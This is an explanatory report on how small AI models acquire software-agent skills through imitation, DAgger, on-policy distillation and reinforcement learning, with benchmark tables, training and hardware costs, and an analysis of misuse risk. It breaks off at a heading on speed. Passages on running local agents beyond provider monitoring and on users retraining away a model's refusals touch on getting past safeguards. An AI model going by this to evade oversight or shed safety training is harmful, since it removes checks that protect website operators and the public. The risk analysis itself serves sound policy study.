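# Lowering the barrier to automation: what happens when small AI models gain complex software skills

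## What does it mean to say that smaller models lower the barrier to automation?

A software agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a terminal, code editor or web browser, reads the result and picks its next action until it finishes the task or runs out of attempts. For some years, only very large models running in company data centres did this well. Researchers have since found ways to pass much of this skill to models small enough to run on a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. Many of them caution that if capable agents become small and cheap, more people can automate more things, including some people who mean harm.

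Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, put the caution about as plainly as anyone. They had trained small models to repair bugs in real software projects, and in an appendix on social impact they note that the method “may also lower the barrier to both beneficial and harmful automation”. The harms they have in mind are malicious changes to code, the discovery of exploitable flaws, and malicious software development on a larger scale. They also worry about the honest user whose agent slips in a subtle bug. They ask for four safeguards:

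- sandboxed execution, meaning that the agent runs in a sealed-off environment where its mistakes cannot reach the rest of the machine;
- restricted access to tools;
- human review of code changes;
- rigorous testing before anyone merges a patch into a project or releases it.

All four depend on the person running the agent choosing to do them, so they suit careless users better than malicious ones.

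Related papers contain similar warnings. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained a small model to operate websites, and they acknowledge in their ethics statement that this “lowers the barrier to deploying autonomous web agents”. The skills that help a user manage email or shop online would also work for spam or scraping (copying a site's content in bulk). To partly mitigate the risk, they trained and tested only on self-hosted sites and dedicated test systems. This protected real websites during the experiments, but it does not limit what people do with the finished model, which they planned to publish. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, built an agent that learns unfamiliar desktop software by trial and error, and they listed automated account creation, spam and surveillance among its possible misuses. Cao, Sathe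 and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, add that a sandbox alone does not make a locally run agent safe. Lee, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SEAD*, mention misleading content and help with harmful planning, although they tested their method only on mathematics problems.

These statements are short, a few paragraphs at most, and no measurements support them. Li and colleagues counted repaired bugs, and Lù and Reddy counted completed web tasks, but nobody counted spam messages, fake accounts, or people who could do something they could not do before. *EffGen* (2026), which presents a system for running agents on small models, goes further and concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it also gives no figures.

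The caution recurs partly for procedural reasons. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist, which Cao and colleagues reprint with their answers. It includes a question about whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and authors who answer no have to explain why. Under the guidance, they should point out any direct path to harmful applications, but they need not do so for generic methods. For example, they don't have to mention that a better general-purpose training algorithm would also speed up deepfakes. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026), on making reasoning models cheaper to run, has no discussion of harms, and the completed checklist marks the missing warning about misuse as a "notable omission". The warning may still be correct, but its appearance in ten papers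 does not amount to ten independent observations.

### The vocabulary

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which largely determines how much memory it needs. At four bits each, 35 billion parameters take up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. In late 2026, that is roughly the upper limit for a small model, meaning one that runs on a single such card or on a laptop. Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time. Mid-tier models are cheaper and less capable, but usually still too large for a personal computer.

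A model has open weights if its developer has published the parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Otherwise the model stays on a company's servers and users send it requests over the internet. The provider is whoever develops a model and releases it or offers it as a service. The deployer is whoever runs an agent and decides what it can access. A local model runs on the user's own machine, so the user is the deployer and no company takes part in the work.

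Post-training is further training that gives a general model particular skills or behaviour. In distillation, a common form of post-training, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". For agents, those outputs are trajectories, which are full records of attempts at a task, including every action and every response from the environment. The scaffold is the program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and carries out the commands it writes. Li and colleagues used the public scaffold OpenHands and allowed at most 100 interactions per task. They scored their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, by resolve rate, the share of issues for which the agent's fix passes hidden tests. The choice of tools affects safety as well as skill. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent's tendency to misbehave depends on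 the model, but whether it can do any damage depends on the tools.

A dual-use technology can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Judging one requires two concepts that are easy to confuse, uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a given AI tool than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving the tool to one group but not another and comparing the results. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. A small model might give a novice a great deal of uplift even though its release adds almost no marginal risk, because an equally good tool was already free to download.

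Lù and Reddy's numbers show how much the choice of comparison matters. Their 9-billion-parameter model completed 41.5% of the tasks on WebArena, a test on realistic websites, up from 31.0% before the extra training. That looks like a large step. But an ordinary open-weight model from the same family, with 27 billion parameters and none of their training, also scored 41.5%. On this test, then, the new model offers an existing ability at a third of the size. That could matter to somebody whose laptop cannot hold the larger model, but it is a much more modest claim than ten points of new capability. (On longer office tasks the larger model stayed well ahead.)

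Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models with open weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
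4. Present evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
5. Ask how hard that addition would be to defend against.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that the research of the time was insufficient to determine the marginal risk. The problem remains more than two years later. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that only copies what is already cheap and accessible adds little risk, but most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. A comparison at release would not settle the question either, because users can later weaken the model's original safety behaviour through further training.

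### Four barriers

At least four separate things can stop a person from automating a task, though the warnings refer to them together as "the barrier". The first is money, whether to pay a programmer or to get access to a model. The second is expertise. The third is permission, where a provider can refuse a request or ban a user. The fourth is visibility, because a provider can see what its users do, keep records, and act on those records or give them to the police.

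In their case for small models, Lù and Reddy describe two problems that frontier models pose for honest users: they are expensive to access, and they send user data to other companies' servers. Sending data to another company troubles a hospital with confidential records, but it also deters a fraudster, whose activity the company could see. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point when they count poor monitoring among the properties of open models that produce both their benefits and their risks.

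A charity worker registering flood victims for aid and a fraudster filing claims under invented names might both want to submit two thousand entries through a form on a public website. The technical work is the same in both cases. Without AI, someone has to write a program that finds each field, handles the page layout and recovers when a submission fails, which takes programming skill or the money to hire a programmer.

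A cheap model on a company's servers removes most of the need for money and expertise. The user describes the form, and the agent writes the script or fills in the pages itself for a small fee. But the user still needs an account, and usually a way to pay. The provider can decline a job that looks like fraud or close the account halfway through, and its records may help an investigator afterwards.

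If a fraudster runs a capable small model on their own laptop, there is no account to close and no company holding a record. The model may refuse, if its developer trained it to, but the user can retrain it or download another. All four barriers can disappear, but they don't always, because the user must own a suitable machine and get the software working, which brings back some of the cost and know-how that the hosted service had removed. For a fraudster with an old laptop and little patience, the hosted model may well remain easier to use. The website's operator also still has limits on submissions and tests to tell people from programs. These defences apply whichever model produces the traffic, but they may not be enough. *How are AI agents used?* raises the possibility of agents with ordinary browser tools flooding government websites designed for human use.

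Low price, open weights and small size lower different barriers. A low price makes a model affordable, and large hosted models can be cheap too. Open weights weaken the developer's control over who uses the model, since it cannot take back files that people have already downloaded. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a sustainable-development institute's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, singles out misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace. Small size makes it practical to run those weights at home, unobserved. These properties often occur together, but not always. A company that hosts a small model still has records of its use. A very large open-weight model needs rented servers, and the server provider at least knows who the customer is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its November update, put open-weight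 models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, but that figure doesn't measure the progress of small models, because the strongest open-weight models are far too big for a laptop.

### The argument in five premises

As Li and colleagues phrase it, the warning is hard to get wrong, because “may” covers almost any outcome. It becomes testable once it is broken into claims that could each turn out false:

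1. Skill at software work transfers from large models to small ones.
2. Small models are cheaper and run in more places.
3. The old barriers were holding some people back.
4. Those people include both helpful and harmful users.
5. Control passes from the provider to the deployer.

Transfer is the easiest of these to test. Good evidence would be a student that does well on tasks unlike its training material, under the same scaffold and scoring as its teacher. A high score on tasks similar to the training set is weaker evidence, and Cao and colleagues admit that their tests on new material mostly stayed within the same broad families of tasks. Students that copy a teacher's habits but stall on long tasks would be evidence against the premise. Repairing a bug also takes different skills from breaking into a network, so the warning about harm needs tests of harmful skills.

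Cost is best measured per finished task, including failed attempts, hardware, electricity and the time of whoever checks the work. An agent that fails three times out of four is not cheap if a person has to find out which attempt succeeded. If hosted models cost less per finished task than a machine at home, the only remaining reasons to run agents locally, good or bad, are that they don't need a provider's permission and that no provider can see what they do.

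It is harder to establish whether the old barriers held anyone back, because that question concerns people who did not act. If newcomers begin to automate once small agents arrive, that would support the claim that the barriers held them back. If the same programmers and criminal groups just work faster, the volume of automation may rise, but no barrier to entry has fallen. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools for attackers with less skill. These sales suggest that expertise was an obstacle, since people pay to get round it, but also that a criminal with some money can get round it without running a model at home.

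Adoption studies can provide evidence about helpful users, and uplift trials and incident reports can provide evidence about harmful ones, provided they identify the model involved. A local agent leaves no log with a provider, so a shortage of reported incidents is only weak evidence that none occurred. The premise that there will be both kinds of user could hold with a thousand honest users for every fraudster, or with a handful of fraudsters who do more damage than the rest do good.

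The claim that providers have less control over how small models are used goes beyond saying that these models lower the price of automation. It is stronger if users can cheaply train away a model's refusals, or if deployers routinely skip sandboxing and review. It is weaker if providers of hosted models rarely catch misuse, since they would then have little control to lose, or if website operators, hosting companies and courts can catch and stop misuse instead.

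## How does a small model learn software skills from a larger one?

Whether a small model learns software skills from a larger one depends a lot on the training method. Four methods dominate the research. In imitation, a student model trains on recordings of a teacher model completing tasks. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts tasks without a teacher, and automated tests score its attempts. In on-policy distillation, the student also attempts the tasks itself, but a teacher model grades every word it writes. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the teacher and student split the turns of each attempt, and the teacher supplies its own answer for every turn, including those the student took.

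A made-up bug shows how they differ. A spreadsheet library drops leading zeros from postcodes when it saves a file, so 02139 becomes 2139. The faulty line is in writer.py. A small model reads the issue, searches the project for "postcode" and opens reader.py, which loads spreadsheets and does not contain the bug.

### Imitating recorded trajectories

Researchers usually call this supervised fine-tuning:

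1. A teacher attempts a large number of tasks, and the researchers save its trajectories.
2. The researchers throw out broken records, and often also those in which the fix failed the tests.
3. The student trains to predict the teacher's next action from everything that came before it, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one).

In its recording of the postcode bug, the teacher looks for the function that saves files, opens writer.py on its second turn, changes a line, runs the tests and submits. The student gets a good example of each of those turns, but none that starts in reader.py, because the teacher never opened that file. When the student later works alone and opens reader.py, the closest examples in its training show a teacher that has just opened the correct file and usually starts editing. So the student may well edit reader.py and submit a patch that fixes nothing.

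The student's own mistakes lead it into situations that differ from those it trained on, which statisticians call covariate shift. On long tasks, these mistakes compound. Suppose the student errs on a share ε of turns while it is on the teacher's path and, in the worst case, gets every turn wrong after leaving it. A mistake on the first turn then makes the whole task wrong, and one halfway through makes half of it wrong, so the expected number of bad turns over a task of T turns can reach about εT²/2. With ε at 1%, that is half a turn in a ten-turn task but 50 turns in a hundred-turn task. If the student kept the same 1% error rate after leaving the path, the expected number would be only εT, or one bad turn in a hundred. Real agents sometimes notice that they are in the wrong file and go back, so εT²/2 is an upper limit.

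### Reinforcement learning from tests

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, and it removes the mismatch because the student trains on its own attempts. The student tries a task several times, and tests return a pass or fail for each attempt. Training then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

A single pass or fail tells the student little about which of its actions helped. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common variant, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Say the student tries the postcode bug eight times, and only once happens to open writer.py and pass. The average score is 0.125. After the algorithm subtracts that average and divides by the spread of the scores, every action in the passing attempt gets a weight of about +2.6, and every action in the seven failures about −0.4. The algorithm therefore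 rewards a pointless detour in the successful attempt as much as the choice of file that made it succeed, and penalises a sensible search in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that followed. This averages out over enough attempts, but if all eight fail, every weight is zero and the student learns nothing from the task, which is common when a weak model faces hard bugs.

### On-policy distillation

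Here the student again takes every action, and a teacher model scores each token afterwards. The score is

log π_teacher(a | s) − log π_student(a | s)

where s is the history so far, a is what the student wrote, and π (the "policy") is the rule by which a model assigns probabilities to its next action. If the student gave "reader.py" a probability of 60% and the teacher gave it 2%, the score is about −3.4, and training makes the student less likely to open that file again. Unlike a failed test, this correction lands on the turn where the mistake happened.

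However, the teacher only grades the student's actions and does not write better ones. The student also keeps choosing the actions after it makes an error, so if it spends thirty turns in reader.py, the teacher grades thirty turns of a failing attempt. Li and colleagues call this a cold-start problem because it is worst early in training, when the student is weakest.

### DAgger

DAgger is a 2011 method for learning sequences of decisions, which Li and colleagues adapted to language-model agents. A random draw decides who acts on each turn, according to the mixture

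μ = βπ_teacher + (1 − β)π_student

On every turn, the teacher generates an action. The scaffold runs that action with probability β and otherwise runs the student's. Either way, the student trains to reproduce the teacher's action, as in imitation. Training took five rounds. In the first, β was 1.0, so the scaffold ran only the teacher's actions. β was 0.8 in the second round and 0.6 in the last three.

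In the postcode task, suppose the draw gives turn two to the student, which opens reader.py. The teacher's answer for that turn is to open writer.py, so the student learns the better choice. By turn three, the contents of reader.py are in the history, and the teacher's answer is to search for the code that saves files. This shows the student how to recover from opening the wrong file, which a recording of a competent teacher would rarely contain. If the draw gives turn three to the teacher, its search is carried out and the remaining turns deal with the actual bug.

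Because the student trains on situations that its own actions lead to, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the task's length rather than its square. But the classical guarantee assumes that β shrinks towards zero, and here it stopped at 0.6. At that setting, the student has a 0.4 chance of taking any given turn, so the chance that it takes five particular turns in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The student therefore seldom went many turns without the teacher during training, and the guarantee applies only loosely to this version.

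Li and colleagues also tried a variant, named after the AggreVaTe algorithm, in which the student takes up to the first 40 turns and the teacher finishes the task.

### What Li and colleagues found

The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and the students were models from the same family with 4 billion (4B) and 8 billion (8B). Training ran on four A100 data-centre GPUs and used 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with runnable tests. Each round drew 512 tasks, and each student trained on at most 2,560 attempts in total. Li and colleagues then tested the students on 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks and on 466 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The other 34, all from one plotting library, failed to build on their system.

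| Share of issues fixed | 4B, held-back tasks | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held-back tasks | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
| Imitation | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |

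DAgger comes first in every column, but plain imitation alone achieves about 70% of the total gain on SWE-bench Verified. DAgger leads on-policy distillation by 3.9 points, or about 18 issues, on that benchmark for the smaller student, and by one issue on the held-back tasks. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but that is less likely given that the order is nearly the same at both sizes and on both tests.

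The researchers also measured drift more directly. They let the 4B student work alone on 100 tasks and measured how far its word probabilities diverged from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is what the theory predicts, although a rise of 0.026 is far from the catastrophe that the worst-case formula allows.

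The comparison may have been unfair to two of the rival methods. The reinforcement-learning students trained on only 293 tasks, so their tiny gains are weak evidence about the method in general. In *FrogNano*, Sordoni (2026) trained a 4B coding agent by reinforcement learning alone, on about 1,500 environments, and describes the result as competitive. The key was a program that kept generating tasks at the limit of the student's current ability, which should make rounds where every attempt fails less common. The imitation students trained on just 684 recordings, because the researchers discarded every teacher attempt that failed its tests. However, the researchers also compared the methods with matched amounts of training, on a fixed set of 100 issues. DAgger reached 26%, while imitation peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

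The untrained 4B model submitted a patch for only about half the issues. After DAgger training it submitted one for 98%, so part of what it learned was to finish. Roughly 330 of those patches did not work. A stronger model judged that about 210 of them had the wrong solution, 65 edited the wrong file and 50 crashed. Wrong-file patches were more common after imitation (about 80) and least common with the AggreVaTe-style variant (about 50), perhaps because students trained with that variant more often saw a teacher recover from a long stretch of the student's own mistakes.

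Li and colleagues conclude that the main remaining bottleneck is long context, meaning that the agent's history outgrows what the model can take in. Their results don't support this very well, because context overflow accounts for more than half of the attempts that produced no patch, but there were only about ten of those. The typical failure is a finished patch with the wrong fix. They also acknowledge that they tested only software repair in a single scaffold, and that the method needs a stronger teacher available throughout, whose quality and running cost affect the result.

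### More data does the same job

A year earlier, in *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) tried plain imitation with the same 4B model and the same teacher. Training on about 400,000 recorded teacher trajectories raised the student from 4.0% to 26.8% on SWE-bench Verified, in a simpler scaffold where the teacher scored 33.2%. DAgger reached 27.3% with at most 2,560 attempts. The scaffolds differ, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but DAgger's advantage seems to be mostly that it reaches about the same score with less data, perhaps a hundredth as much.

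When data is plentiful, simple imitation achieves much more than either. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA used an open-weight teacher with 480 billion parameters and trained in two stages. For the first, they told the teacher to fix bugs by reading the project's code without running it. Getting an old project to run is often the hardest part of collecting training data, so this let them use 150,000 code changes, many from projects that would have been hard to set up. They kept 300,000 of the resulting trajectories. The second stage added 13,000 trajectories in which the teacher could run code and tests as usual.

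The resulting 7B student solved 52.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the 14B student 60.8% and the 32B student 62.2%, compared with 69.6% for the teacher. Because the students trained only on Python, tests in other languages are a fairer check of whether the skill transfers. On a multilingual set, the 32B student solved 44.1% and the teacher 54.7%, using the same scaffold. The student fell further behind the teacher than it had on SWE-bench Verified, but it kept most of its skill.

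The gap between student and teacher is wider on harder tasks. In *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) trained a 30B student on recordings of two open-weight teachers working in nine programming languages. The student reached 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points behind the weaker teacher. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it fixed 36.8% of tasks, compared with the same teacher's 53.6%. In one scaffold, the student also got stuck in loops on 5 to 10% of tasks until it ran out of turns. So the small models are not full substitutes for their teachers, and results on a familiar benchmark can understate the gap.

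### What the training costs

In *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a small team at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI set out to make imitation as cheap as they could. They report that their 32-billion-parameter agent cost about $2,000 for data and training together, or 40 GPU-days. It fixed 54.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified when it could hold 64,000 tokens of history, and 49.5% with half that.

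Most of the saving came from dropping the tests. Their method starts by picking a random function in any codebase and telling a teacher, vaguely, that there is some type of problem near it. The teacher makes a change and writes a description of it, in the style of a request from a human developer. Then the teacher starts afresh with only the description and tries to make the same change again. The researchers compare the two patches by their overlap,

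r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

which is the share of changed lines in the first patch that also appear in the second. They had meant to keep only pairs with a high r. But students trained on attempts with no overlap at all did just as well, at least up to the 7,400 examples they tried. The team's explanation is that even a failed attempt demonstrates useful things, such as how to navigate a project and turn an intention into an edit. If that holds more widely, the imitation students in the DAgger experiment lost useful material when their trainers threw out the teacher's failed attempts at more than 1,600 tasks.

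Reinforcement learning costs far more. Together AI, a cloud-computing company, trained its agent DeepSWE for six days on 64 H100 GPUs, or 384 GPU-days. DeepSWE started from the same 32B model as SERA, and Shen and colleagues list its score as 42.2%. From curves fitted to their results, they estimate that their own recipe is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning for equal performance. The $2,000 covers generating the data and training, but not the many experiments that led to the recipe, which somebody copying the published method does not have to repeat.

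The same method can specialise a model in one code repository for about $1,300, the price of generating 8,000 trajectories. The students roughly matched their 110-billion-parameter teacher on two large Python projects, scoring 52.2% to the teacher's 51.2% on Django and 51.1% to its 48.9% on Sympy. On a third, Sphinx, the student scored 37.1% and the teacher 43.5%. General training data did not bring a student up to the teacher's level on Django, even with twice as many examples. A company could use the method to build an agent for its private code without sending any of that code to an outside provider.

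### Published trajectories

Imitation costs even less when someone else has already paid to run the teacher and published its output. Nebius (*OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*) and Together AI (*coderforge preview*) have each put a large collection online, as have several of the teams above. The largest by far is *SWE ZERO 12M trajectories*, from Xiang Li (2026).

| Publisher | Trajectories | Model that produced them |
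|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 67,074 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| Shen and colleagues | over 200,000 | GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6 |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 207,489 | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B |
| Together AI | about 258,000 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| Ludwig and colleagues | about 313,000 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| Olmedo | about 400,000 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Xiang Li | 12.3 million | mini-coder-1.7b |

Every model in the right-hand column has open weights. The last one, mini-coder-1.7b, is itself a student, trained on another model's output in Olmedo's project. Its 12.3 million trajectories are short, unchecked and mostly unfinished. When Xiang Li trained an 8B model on 100,000 of them, its score on 100 test issues rose from zero to 5.3%. The set is meant for an early stage of training, before better examples, but the result still shows that the number of trajectories is a poor guide to what a student will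 learn from them. By contrast, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a 30B student's score rose from 22% to 60% after training on 71,498 trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model.

Researchers are also applying this method beyond bug repair. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zhao (2026) built 1,500 practice environments from real professional work and trained a 27B model to imitate long trajectories from them. The model improved on all 12 benchmarks, which included general reasoning as well as coding.

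Records of closed models' behaviour are public too. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects about 18,000 sessions in which developers used Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and other coding agents on public projects, with every prompt and tool call. The developers were doing their ordinary work and weren't trying to train a student model. A closed model's behaviour can therefore end up in a public dataset without its provider's involvement.

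### Can a model learn without a teacher?

Student models are normally pretrained on a large part of the internet before they train on trajectories. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, December 2026) took imitation to an extreme by skipping that step. Its models started from random weights and trained only on records of 1,756,559 agent sessions. The largest, with 905 million parameters (not counting its vocabulary table), solved 34 of 91 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The smallest, with 22.8 million, solved three.

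The 91 issues are an easier selection, which at least three small models from an earlier project had already solved. If the 905M model solved nothing else, its score over the 484 issues that Chai could grade would be 7%. To solve one issue, the tiny model had to make a function return a copy of a dictionary instead of the original, a fix that the person who reported the issue had already suggested. Chai checked that no test issue's description or reference fix appeared in the training data. The network's design also mattered, since a standard design of the same size solved 25 of the 91 after training on the same records.

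Chai describes this as training with "no teacher", which is true in that no other model answered questions or graded the student during training. But other models wrote the sessions. Chai lists OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code among the scaffolds they came from, but the name of a scaffold does not identify the model that ran inside it. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's Claude models, yet Shen and colleagues supply a connector that lets their own agent run in Claude Code. The large public sets of sessions in the OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent formats came mostly from Qwen models.

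A closely related project gives a clearer trail. nanoswe trained a 2.8B model from random numbers for about $285 of computing time, and it fixes 8.5% of SWE-bench Verified. Its sources include Olmedo's set, a collection of the read-only kind that Ludwig and colleagues introduced, and SWE-smith, whose makers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher, according to Shen and colleagues. So a closed frontier model probably contributed, some time ago and at one remove. (The nanoswe model also has no safety training of any kind, so there are no refusals for a user to remove.)

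These scores are far below the 27% that a 4B model reached with DAgger or with Olmedo's recordings. Agent records alone can teach a model to search, edit and submit, but much of the ability to find the right fix still seems to come from general training on text and code.

### Whose consent does training require?

What a recipe needs from a teacher determines how much say the teacher's provider has:

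- **Imitation** needs only text, and somebody can record that text once for everyone. After publication, the provider has no control over the copies.
- **DAgger** also needs only text, so a closed model could serve as teacher. But the teacher has to answer live, on every turn the student reaches. Five rounds of 512 attempts, at up to 100 turns each, could mean as many as 256,000 requests, which a provider could notice and refuse, and which its terms of service may forbid.
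- **On-policy distillation** needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's own words. Li and colleagues rule out closed models such as GPT and Gemini for this reason. In practice the trainer needs a teacher with open weights.
- **Reinforcement learning** needs no teacher, so there is no provider to ask. It does need runnable tests, a lot of computing time and a student that already succeeds now and then.

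A closed provider can make imitation harder by hiding the model's reasoning and showing only its final actions. Shen and colleagues chose open teachers partly because they consider full reasoning traces essential to data quality. With an open teacher, the provider has no leverage under any of the four recipes, because the trainer runs the teacher too. In their experiments, a weaker open model taught as well as a stronger one until the dataset became large.

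Hardware is a harder obstacle to overcome. The 110B teacher that generated part of the SERA data runs on eight H100 GPUs, or on two in compressed form, and even the DAgger experiment took four A100s. Hardly anyone has these at home, so most independent trainers would have to rent them. The smallest students need less hardware, and Olmedo's can be trained further on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. But most people who want a small agent don't need to train one, because Olmedo, Shen and colleagues, and the NVIDIA teams released their finished models along with the data.

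## What can small software agents do today, and what do they cost to run?

The best small models of late 2026 are well ahead of the student models that Li, Ludwig and their colleagues trained. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026. It has 27 billion parameters and runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Inkling 2 Mini, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released on 20 November, has 26.4 billion parameters and takes up about 20 gigabytes. Its developers used it to build a playable flight simulator on a laptop with no internet connection. Both models have open weights and fix nearly 80% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62% for Ludwig and colleagues' best student model.

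The table compares these small models with Qwen's previous small model and three large closed models from the summer of 2026. The scores come from Qwen, Alibaba Cloud, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) and a German news article, KIberblick's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). The closed models' scores come from a comparison Qwen made for its own 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship.

| Tasks completed (%) | Qwen3.6-27B (April) | Qwen3.8-27B (August) | Inkling 2 Mini (November) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
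|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 77.8 | 79.2 | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5 | 61.7 | – | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 71.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 13.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |

Terminal-Bench consists of tasks done in a command-line terminal. DeepSWE 1.1 is another coding benchmark, unrelated to Together AI's DeepSWE agent. The test set-ups vary between columns, so gaps of a few points mean little.

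SWE-bench Verified no longer separates these models. Between April and August, Qwen's small model gained less than a point on it but tripled its DeepSWE score. The small models remain well behind on most of the harder tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the three in the table.

Qwen also compares its 27B model with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026, and reports that the small model leads on SWE-bench Pro by 61.7% to 53.4%. But Qwen corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark and reran the other models on the corrected version, while for Opus it used Anthropic's published score. On Terminal-Bench, Opus leads by 78.2% to 73.0%.

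Small agents can now also operate ordinary desktop software. Qwen3.8-27B completes 84.3% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, up from 63.9% for its predecessor. Small agents do much worse on long professional tasks. The same model scores 33.4% on JobBench, a set of professional tasks, and passes 20.4% of Agents' Last Exam on the first try.

### Fitting a model onto one graphics card

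Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 GB, more than a consumer graphics card holds. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. At four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. The software splits the weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale factor, and rounds every weight to a whole number of steps. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.034 becomes three steps, or 0.03. Each calculation adds up thousands of weights, so the rounding errors partly cancel out, and a four-bit model usually performs almost as well as the original. Performance drops more at one or two bits. Thinking Machines reduced the loss from quantisation by training most of Inkling 2 Mini's weights in a four-bit format.

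At half a byte each, 27 billion parameters should take 13.5 GB. The four-bit version that Microsoft prepared takes about 18 GB, according to Meswani (2026), in *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*. The model's published design suggests where most of the other 4.5 GB goes:

- One 16-bit scale factor for every 32 weights, a common arrangement, adds half a bit per weight, or about 1.7 GB.
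- The model has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and stores 5,120 numbers for each, which makes 1.27 billion parameters. Packagers often leave this table at 16 bits because errors in it do more harm. That adds about 1.9 GB.
- The part of the model that handles images takes some space too. For Inkling 2 Mini, Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a guide to running the model at home, lists it at 0.64 GB.

These add up to a little over 4 GB, though different packagers make different choices.

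The rest of the card's memory holds the agent's history. To avoid rereading everything at each step, the model keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token so far. In Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers have a cache that grows with the history. Each of them stores a key and a value for four "heads", with 256 numbers apiece, so the model stores

16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token.

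At two bytes per number, the cache for a history of 64K tokens takes 4.3 GB. Added to the 18 GB for the model, that just fits on a 24 GB card. The cache for the model's maximum of 262K tokens would take 17.2 GB, which together with the model is too much for a 32 GB card. Storing the cache at one byte per number halves it and brings the total to about 27 GB. These figures agree with Meswani's limits of 64K tokens for a 24 GB card and up to 262K for one with 32 GB or more. If all 64 layers had a growing cache, 64K tokens would take 17 GB at two bytes per number.

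The published scores therefore don't quite describe what a 24 GB card can do. Qwen ran SWE-bench Pro with a 256K-token window, four times what fits on the card. Shen and colleagues' agent scored lower with a shorter history, so somebody using Qwen3.8-27B at home will probably score below 61.7% on tasks with long histories.

People whose computers have less memory can run a less precise version of Inkling 2 Mini, which Unsloth lists as needing 13 to 15 GB at three bits and 9 GB at one bit. Thinking Machines Lab also makes Inkling 2 Small, which is much larger despite its name. It has 594 billion parameters, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), and would need almost 300 GB at four bits.

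Local models are now easy to install without most of the technical knowledge they once required, though a beginner still has to own a suitable computer. Ollama's download page *inkling-2-mini* recommends a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory and gives a single command that connects the model to the Claude Code scaffold.

### Speed and sparse activation

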